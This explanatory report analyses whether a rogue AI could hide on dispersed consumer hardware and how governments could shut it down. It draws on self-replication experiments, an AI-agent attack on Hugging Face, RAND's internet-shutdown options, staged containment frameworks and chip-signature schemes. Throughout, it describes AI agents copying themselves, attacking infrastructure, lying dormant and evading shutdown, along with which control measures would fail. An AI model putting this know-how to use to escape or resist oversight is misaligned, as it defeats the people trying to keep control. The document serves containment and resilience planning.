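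The incident is weaker evidence about hiding because, as far as the investigators could tell, the agents were trying to get test answers, not to survive. They left logs on an outside machine, and Hugging Face later recovered them. An AI trying to stay hidden might have avoided leaving those logs.

### The hardware a large model needs

Most dispersed infrastructure can't run a capable AI, which is the best argument against the worry that it would help a rogue AI hide. Pump controllers and solar inverters, for example, have far too little memory. A rogue AI might relay messages through them or damage the equipment they control, but it would have to run elsewhere.

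The weights of a trillion-parameter model, about the size of some of the largest open-weight models, take up 500 gigabytes (GB) at 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter. They have to fit in fast memory for the model to run at a useful speed, and a high-end consumer graphics card has 24 or 32 GB. The table gives the minimum number of cards needed to hold the weights alone. The model also needs memory for the text it is working on.

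| Parameters | Size at 4 bits each | 24 GB cards | 32 GB cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 1 | 1 |
| 122 billion | 61 GB | 3 | 2 |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | 21 | 16 |

Few homes have 16 such cards. At full load they would draw about 9 kilowatts, several times the average use of an American household, and the owner would probably notice the heat and the electricity bill. A rogue AI could instead divide the model among 16 homes with one card each, but the connections between them would slow it down. The calculation for each token (a word or piece of a word) has to pass through all 16 parts in order. If each transfer between homes takes 30 milliseconds, one token takes about half a second, and a task that needs 100,000 tokens would take more than 13 hours.

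In 2022 the Petals project openly ran BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on consumer graphics cards connected over the internet, at about one token per second. Such a network can work on several tasks at once, so its total output can be higher than the speed of a single task suggests.

Home computers are also unreliable. If each of the 16 is available 95 percent of the time, independently, all 16 are available together only 44 percent of the time. Keeping two machines for each part would raise this to 96 percent but would need 32 homes. Sending out the weights would take more than two days over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second. A data center with a link 500 times faster could send them in under seven minutes.

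Hintze (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Self-Replicating Language Models*. Copying a large model's file takes few resources, but running the model takes enough that a current model spreading secretly would be easy to detect. Hintze adds that better hardware and algorithms may change this.

Sales figures give a rough idea of where the hardware is. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sold about $115 billion of data-center products in the year to January 2025 and about $11 billion of gaming products. These figures overstate how concentrated computing power is, because gaming cards provide more arithmetic per dollar and some data-center chips go to small sites. Still, most new AI computing power is probably at sites with professional staff, large power connections and an owner who can switch it off.

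Small models weaken the hardware argument. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself in a third of the Palisade runs, fits on one consumer graphics card when stored at 4 bits per parameter, although Palisade ran it on a data-center chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. AISI reported in 2025 that open models trailed closed ones by four to eight months. If developers keep fitting more ability into the same memory, home computers will be able to run models as capable as those that need a server today.

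Even very small models can reproduce, but that alone doesn't make them dangerous. Hintze had AI models write short programs that train a tiny language model to output the same program. Five of nine leading models succeeded, as did two open-weight models of around 30 billion parameters. The first replicator had about 1.2 million parameters and could do nothing except reproduce. When Hintze followed it for three generations, 43 of its 60 offspring were exact copies, and every error in the others was fatal.

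Hintze also points out that an AI that copies its own file doesn't evolve, because the copies are identical. They would share the same flaws, so a method that detects or disables one copy might work on the rest. However, Air and colleagues found that the software around each copy varied from run to run, so defenders couldn't rely on finding the same traces everywhere.

An AI can survive without running. A 500 GB file fits on an ordinary portable drive, and the dormant copies that worry Gruetzemacher would use no graphics card and almost no power. Large file transfers might reveal the copies while they spread, but afterwards an inspector would have to search storage, and the world has far more storage than AI hardware. Hidden copies hardly matter for a publicly available model, since anyone can download it again. In some of the Palisade runs, agents downloaded the model again instead of copying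 the weights from the first machine.

Dispersing water and electricity therefore adds few places where a capable AI could run, far fewer than giving every town or home powerful AI computers to run its own models.

### Stopping an AI that has spread worldwide

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined for RAND whether governments could cut a rogue AI's copies off from one another if it spread around the world. He looked for measures with worldwide reach that the United States could take quickly and alone, and assumed the AI was so dangerous that stopping it would justify severe damage to society.

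He thinks physically shutting down the internet is infeasible. Networks connect at more than 1,000 exchange points, and over 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. Governments would need thousands of people at hundreds of sites to disconnect them. Even then, satellites and private links between large companies would carry some traffic.

Internet traffic is much more concentrated than the number of sites suggests. Undersea cables reportedly carry more than 99 percent of traffic between continents. By one estimate, 50 to 70 percent of all traffic in 2016 passed through data centers in Loudoun County, Virginia. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and important groups of cables would probably disrupt a large majority of traffic. Albert and colleagues found the same vulnerability in their map of the internet.

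Disruption might slow an AI that needs to send 500 GB files. It would do less to stop copies of the AI from coordinating, since a short message can travel over a poor connection. The damage to people could be enormous, because hospitals, payments and industrial controls use the same exchanges. Vermeer warns that the harm would be greatest without earlier work on resilience.

Governments could also interfere with the systems that direct traffic. The internet's directory of names depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organizations, nine of them based in the United States. Switching off all 13 would be more practical than cutting cables, but other computers keep copies of the directory, so most names would keep working for about a day. A capable AI might not need the directory at all. Governments could instead have the largest network companies stop announcing routes, but this would require control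 of nearly all of them at once, and most are probably outside the United States.

Vermeer's most extreme option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the atmosphere, creating electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics. Covering a tenth of the world's land with strong pulses might take about 150 explosions. Ordinary buildings would shield much of the equipment inside, but the pulses could badly damage the power grid that people need. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

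The last option is to release specialized AI programs that compete with the rogue AI for computing power or hunt down its copies. Such programs are speculative, and people might lose control of them too.

Shutting down the internet, by any method, would not remove the AI from computers it already occupied. People would have to find and erase each copy without the internet to coordinate the search. The history of malware suggests this could take years.

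Vermeer left out more local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centers, and actions that require other countries' agreement. His study therefore gives strong reason to doubt that one government could improvise a worldwide shutdown, but it is much weaker evidence about what several governments could do with a plan made in advance.

### Surviving and gaining power

A rogue AI that keeps a copy of itself running has not yet taken over. The Conficker worm was still on nearly a million machines six years after its creators lost contact with it, and it had no power over anyone.

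To take over, an AI would have to use its hidden copies to gain control of things people need, which is harder to hide than the copies themselves. Running more copies takes more graphics cards and electricity. If the AI rents computers instead of hijacking them, it has to pay companies that can check their customers and close accounts.

The rogue AI would also face far better-equipped rivals. The 5,000 hijacked machines in the earlier example might each run a small model, while a single large data center can hold more than 100,000 faster chips. Thousands of copies of a weak model don't have the abilities of one strong model, although they could carry out a lot of fraud or hacking.

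Hidden copies also depend on the owners they are hiding from, who supply the electricity, replace broken parts and sometimes wipe a machine for reasons unrelated to AI. In the extreme scenario, Vermeer assumes that the AI can survive without human maintainers, but an AI running on hijacked home computers could not.

Hiding could still give an AI time to gather money, accomplices or access to better hardware. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. They add that open models are harder to monitor, because people can run and modify them with little oversight.

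Waiting has a disadvantage for the AI too. A copy that lies dormant for five years keeps the abilities it had at the start, while defenders' models and software improve. If stronger AI systems are working reliably for people when it becomes active again, it may be little more than a nuisance. If those systems are untrustworthy, the old copy is unlikely to be the main danger.

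## Dispersing what people need while keeping AI hardware concentrated

Governments could spread water, food, emergency power and payments over many independent operators while keeping the hardware that advanced AI needs in relatively few places, where inspectors can watch it and staff can switch it off. This might avoid much of the conflict between protecting people and denying a rogue AI places to hide. The evidence on whether it could work comes mostly from response plans, role-playing exercises and proposals for controlling AI chips.

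### What officials would switch off

In May 2026 Gruetzemacher published a framework for responding after people lose control of an AI. It starts from his list of the five kinds of infrastructure that an AI needs to operate worldwide. The list is ordered roughly by how much shutting each one down would harm people, from data centers to power. An AI might survive in a single region with only some of the five.

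The right response depends on whether the AI is working against people. If many AI systems are reacting to one another too fast for anyone to intervene, he recommends circuit breakers, which cut connections automatically and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading during a crash. Against an AI that deliberately resists control, officials would escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they confirmed the threat was gone. He sorts containment measures into three classes.

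| Class | How far the shutdown goes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No further than a single facility | A developer isolates or stops an AI in its own data center |
| 1 | Parts of critical infrastructure | Officials shut cloud regions, cut networks or disable robots |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Officials cut power and production, accepting catastrophic harm |

OpenAI's shutdown of the agents that attacked Hugging Face would probably count as Class 0, because the company stopped them on its own hardware. Gruetzemacher would use Class 1 or 2 only when the damage from the incident was at least comparable to the damage the shutdown itself would cause.

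Even a successful shutdown might have to last a long time. The dormant copies that worry Gruetzemacher could include a small program that monitors the news and restarts the AI once people restore the networks. Officials would have to find such copies before ending the shutdown, and until then everyone would have to live without whatever was switched off.

### Making a shutdown survivable

Gruetzemacher divides resilience into two forms. The first keeps a shutdown possible, however capable the AI is, by relying on controls the AI can't override. The second limits the harm a shutdown does to people, which makes leaders more willing to order one.

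An invented example shows how much survivability could matter. Suppose that cutting a country's power for two weeks would kill 200,000 people, mainly because water, heating and hospitals would fail, but only 5,000 if people had local supplies. Suppose also that a rogue AI would kill two million people unless the power was cut. Leaders who wanted to minimize expected deaths would need to be more than 10 percent sure of the threat before cutting the power if people had no local supplies, but only 0.25 percent sure if they did. Gruetzemacher expects that leaders may not get high-confidence evidence quickly, so they may be more likely to act in time if the threshold is lower.

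The better-prepared country would also shut down by mistake more often. If one alarm in 100 were real, its leaders would act on all of them, and the 99 mistaken shutdowns would kill 495,000 people. That is still far fewer than two million, but after the first few mistakes the public might not tolerate another shutdown.

Gruetzemacher thinks food is probably the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, though he says no state has acted on their findings. He also prioritizes medicines and backup power, and notes that losing natural gas would be especially dangerous in a cold winter. The supplies needed depend on how long the shutdown lasts. Braham's water tower holds two days of water, so the city would also need a way to run the pumps during a two-week shutdown.

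To keep a shutdown possible, he proposes that every large system for generating or distributing power have a rapid shutdown control that people operate physically and that nobody can bypass through a computer. Two people with physical credentials would have to approve a restart, so an AI couldn't restore the power by deceiving one operator.

Autonomous robots would need fresh cryptographic permission at regular intervals from a system under human control. Their hardware or firmware (the basic code built into a device) would enforce this, so ordinary software couldn't override it. If each permission lasted 24 hours, a captured robot could keep working for up to a day after people stopped renewing its permission. Shorter permissions would stop it sooner, but then a brief network failure would also stop robots that people needed.

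Gruetzemacher wants circuit breakers to disconnect by default if anyone compromises them. This protects against capture but helps an attacker who only wants to cut the power, since tampering with a breaker would be enough. The attacker would gain less from an outage if towns could manage without the grid for a while.

He presents these ideas as examples that need much more technical work. His framework leaves out how people would detect a rogue AI and confirm what it was. He also says little about cooperation between countries, although he thinks a country could contain an AI that had spread across borders only by cooperating with other countries or violating their sovereignty.

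### What officials asked for in RAND's exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called Robot Insurgency that RAND ran four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Participants played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and staff, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organizations. Everyone in the fourth group had government experience, but only one person in the third group did.

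Each session lasted two hours. In the first half, a cyberattack hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible, and participants had to recommend a response. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had caused the attack, were spreading worldwide, and had started taking over factories. The agents didn't communicate, and their motives were unknown.

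Participants most wanted to know who had attacked, because the answer could reverse their advice. They might mobilize forces near Taiwan if China was responsible, but they would need China's help to lock down networks if the attacker was a rogue AI. This uncertainty was realistic, as the delay in tracing the Hugging Face attack later showed. Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that attackers might have compromised.

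All four groups wanted to shut down vulnerable machines but doubted the government could do it. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, how to coordinate with the companies that made them, or what secondary harm a shutdown would cause. Some suggested building physical switches into the machines. All four groups also wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure such as finance, food and health care. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once AI agents had spread so far, so the country would have to prepare plans and backups before the crisis.

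A role-playing exercise can show which questions people ask under pressure and which tools they find they lack, but not how likely such a crisis is or whether the tools would work. The RAND team decided in advance that the AI agents had already spread around the world, which helps explain why participants were so pessimistic.

The exercise also didn't test whether better backups would make leaders more willing to order a shutdown, because no group played in a country that had them. Smith and colleagues suggest having future groups play a version in which the country has invested in protecting its infrastructure. If RAND gave that version to half the groups and compared how soon each half ordered a shutdown, it could test Gruetzemacher's argument fairly directly.

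### Switching off AI chips

In his 2025 essay on d/acc, Buterin says that if liability laws were not enough, he would support giving the world the ability to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment, so that people had time to prepare. Each new piece of industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that let it run only if it received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of which had no military ties. If any of them refused to sign, all the hardware would stop.

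The scheme would take years to become effective because older hardware would keep running without signatures. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year, all new chips need signatures and no old ones are retired. After *n* years, the old chips would make up 1/2ⁿ of the stock. Chips that need signatures would make up 90 percent after a little over three years and 99 percent after almost seven. Retiring old chips would speed this up.

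Cutting the number of AI chips by 99 percent would leave a tenth as many as cutting it by 90 percent. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the world had AI chips equivalent to 15.7 million of Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-center chip. The largest data centers each held the equivalent of about 300,000. A 90 percent cut would have left enough chips to fill about five such data centers, and a 99 percent cut would have left enough to fill about half of one.

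In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose tracking every high-end AI chip, much as governments track enriched uranium. Sellers would need a license that names the buyer, and owners would report any resale or move. Inspectors would check that chips were at their recorded locations, and officials would verify the disposal of old ones. The main aim is to keep chips away from terrorists and smugglers, but officials could also use the records to identify which sites to shut down in an emergency.

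Chips could also help prove their location. A trusted server would send a chip a message and time its reply. Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can't be more than 300 kilometers away. A chip could disable itself if it had crossed a forbidden border or failed to renew its authorization.

Hendrycks and colleagues think firmware updates could add these features to existing chips. Rahman (2026) is less optimistic in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, pointing out that current hardware lacks location checks and that many chips already in use can't get them through an update. The records and inspections wouldn't have this problem.

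### Who controls the switch

One objection is that anyone who can switch off the world's AI chips has a great deal of power. Buterin himself warns in the same essay that "the center is often itself the source of risk". Some participants in the RAND exercise also worried about security and civil rights if manufacturers built shutdown switches into many products.

Buterin's main reply is that the switch would use the same signatures for every device, so the signers couldn't punish one company or quietly exempt one army. He would leave consumer hardware alone, and he expects the nuisance of going online every week to discourage governments from extending the scheme to it. Hendrycks and colleagues want controls that distinguish between users, so that they can disable smuggled chips while lawful ones keep running. Such controls are more useful against criminals but easier to abuse against a political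 opponent.

Requiring three signatures makes it hard to keep the chips running improperly but easy to stop them. Suppose an AI has a 10 percent chance of corrupting each of the three bodies, independently. If all three want a pause, the AI has to corrupt all of them to keep the chips running, and it has a 0.1 percent chance of doing that. If it wants to stop everyone's chips, it has to corrupt only one body, and its chance is 27 percent. Requiring any two signatures would make both chances 2.8 percent, but then a single worried body couldn't order a pause.

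A pause would also switch off AI that defenders were using. Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 attack with a model on its own computers, and a company in its position might be unable to do that when it most needed to. An exemption for defenders would reopen the loophole that Buterin wants to close, because every military would apply for it. His exemption for consumer hardware would let both defenders and attackers keep using smaller models.

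If the trusted chip had a flaw that let an AI bypass it, every industrial device with that design could run during a pause. Several manufacturers could build the chip differently, but each version would need its own security checks.

The controls on AI hardware protect against different things from local supplies, and some of them create new ways to disable useful systems.

| Measure | Capture | Disablement | Footholds |
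|---|---|---|---|
| Local food, water and power | A captured grid gives an AI less hold over towns | Essential services keep running | Small generators could power some of an AI's machines |
| Physical shutdown controls on large power systems | Staff can stop a captured plant | An intruder on site could cause a blackout | Stored copies survive until the power returns |
| Renewable permission for robots | Captured robots stop when it expires | Blocking renewals stops useful robots | Copies on other computers remain |
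| Weekly signatures for AI chips | A captured data center stops within about a week | One signer can stop every data center | Home computers and stored copies remain |
| Chip tracking | An AI has more trouble gathering chips secretly | Faulty locks could stop lawful users | Inspectors find large sites more easily than single cards |

A week is a long time for an AI that can copy itself in under an hour, as some models did in Palisade's tests. The signatures would therefore work better for a planned pause than for an emergency shutdown, which would still require a switch on site at each data center.

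### Power and networks that serve both people and AI

People and AI use the same power grid, so cutting it would hurt both. Local generators would let people manage without it, but they could also power a rogue AI's computers. The size of this risk depends on how much power those computers need. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives the initial size of xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis as 350 megawatts. That is as much power as 3,500 of the 100-kilowatt microgrids that might supply a town's waterworks and clinic.

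A smaller AI could run on one of those microgrids. Sixteen consumer graphics cards can hold a trillion-parameter model and together draw about 9 kilowatts. A 100-kilowatt microgrid could power 11 such sets, but only if the pumps and the clinic went without power, which someone would notice. Towns could reduce the risk further by wiring the emergency supply only to essential equipment. A house with solar panels and a battery could run a small model on a single card through a national blackout, and the owner might not notice.

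Data centers with backup generators can keep running when the grid fails, so cutting a region's power might leave the people nearby without electricity while the AI kept working. A shutdown control has to stop the generators and batteries inside the data center as well as the supply from outside. If staff can do that, officials may not need to cut anyone else's power. This is a strong argument for keeping AI hardware in a limited number of known places.

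Networks are harder to separate because a hospital's messages and an AI's may travel through the same cables. Local-first software and offline payments would help people manage during a network shutdown, and local radio or telephone systems could carry urgent messages. Gruetzemacher argues that a partial shutdown can still be useful, and Vermeer thought it more realistic than cutting off the whole internet. But an AI on consumer devices might survive either a partial or a complete shutdown, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that Class 1 measures might not reach it.

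### Training across many sites

The plan also depends on AI continuing to need large, visible data centers. Training a model takes many chips that constantly exchange results, which is easiest when they are in one building. But newer methods let each site train its own copy for a while before the sites combine their changes, so slower connections are enough.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two ways of spreading out AI training that policymakers often confuse: distributed training, in which a developer uses several data centers, and decentralized training, in which a community of contributors pools its hardware. Both could make AI harder to detect and shut down, but only decentralized training clearly disperses control.

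Large companies can already train one model at several sites. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters in two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart, at over 96 percent of the speed it had achieved in one. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) introduced a method for splitting training into separate "islands" in data centers around the world, so that equipment failures on one island barely affect the others. The company can still stop the whole run, but if an AI took control of the system that manages it, shutting down one site would leave the others running.

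Epoch AI found that, at the end of 2025, the largest models from community projects had used about a thousandth of the computing used for the leading models. The computing used by these projects was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading models. If both trends continued, the projects would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI considers the technical problems solvable but thinks the projects are unlikely to catch up before 2030, mainly because they would struggle to gather enough chips.

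Chip controls depend on the difficulty of training capable models without concentrated hardware, which some developers hope to overcome. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) proposes dividing training into pieces that consumer hardware can handle, so that networks of smaller participants could train such models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps scaling, governments could within a decade lose the ability to detect the largest training runs.

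Rahman concludes that a determined, well-funded developer could already use scattered hardware to evade rules that apply only to large clusters. He bases this on a simulation that extrapolates well beyond the largest published training run on scattered hardware, which produced the 72-billion-parameter model Covenant-72B. He recommends chip registries, inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. Spreading hardware over many sites requires more people to install and maintain it, any of whom could report the operation.

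There are also reasons to disperse AI itself. Kryś and colleagues mention that decentralized AI could limit harmful concentrations of power. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) calls for a more resilient AI ecosystem so that rival states have less reason to attack it. Hendrycks and colleagues instead expect states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects, which requires the projects to remain vulnerable.

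These aims partly conflict with easy shutdown. A country could have 20 data centers with different owners, each with a shutdown switch that its own staff control. An enemy would find it hard to destroy them all, and no single company would command them. The government could still order a shutdown, but all 20 crews would have to obey.

### Models that anyone can download

Developers can distribute an AI widely while keeping its training centralized. In September 2026, Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced what it called the largest open training run in history, using computing power donated by a foundation. The project, Marin, publishes its code, experiments and logs during training, and expected to finish the main stage on December 1. The model uses only 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token, which reduces the computing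 required, but it still needs access to all of them. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up about 268 gigabytes, so holding them in graphics memory would require at least nine consumer cards with 32 gigabytes each.

Open development lets outside researchers inspect how a model was built. But once developers release the weights, they can't recall them. If the model could help build weapons of mass destruction, Hendrycks and colleagues consider releasing the weights worse than having a rival superpower steal them, because terrorists could use the model too.

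Hardware controls would still have some effect after a model's weights were released. Officials couldn't delete every copy of the weights, but they could switch off most of the machines able to run thousands of copies at once. The remaining copies would be limited to home computers and chips missing from official records.

This protection weakens as hardware and software improve. Buterin thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today, so he calls his scheme a stopgap. If he is right, weekly signatures on industrial chips would not stop a laptop in 2031 from running an AI that needs a supercomputer in 2026.
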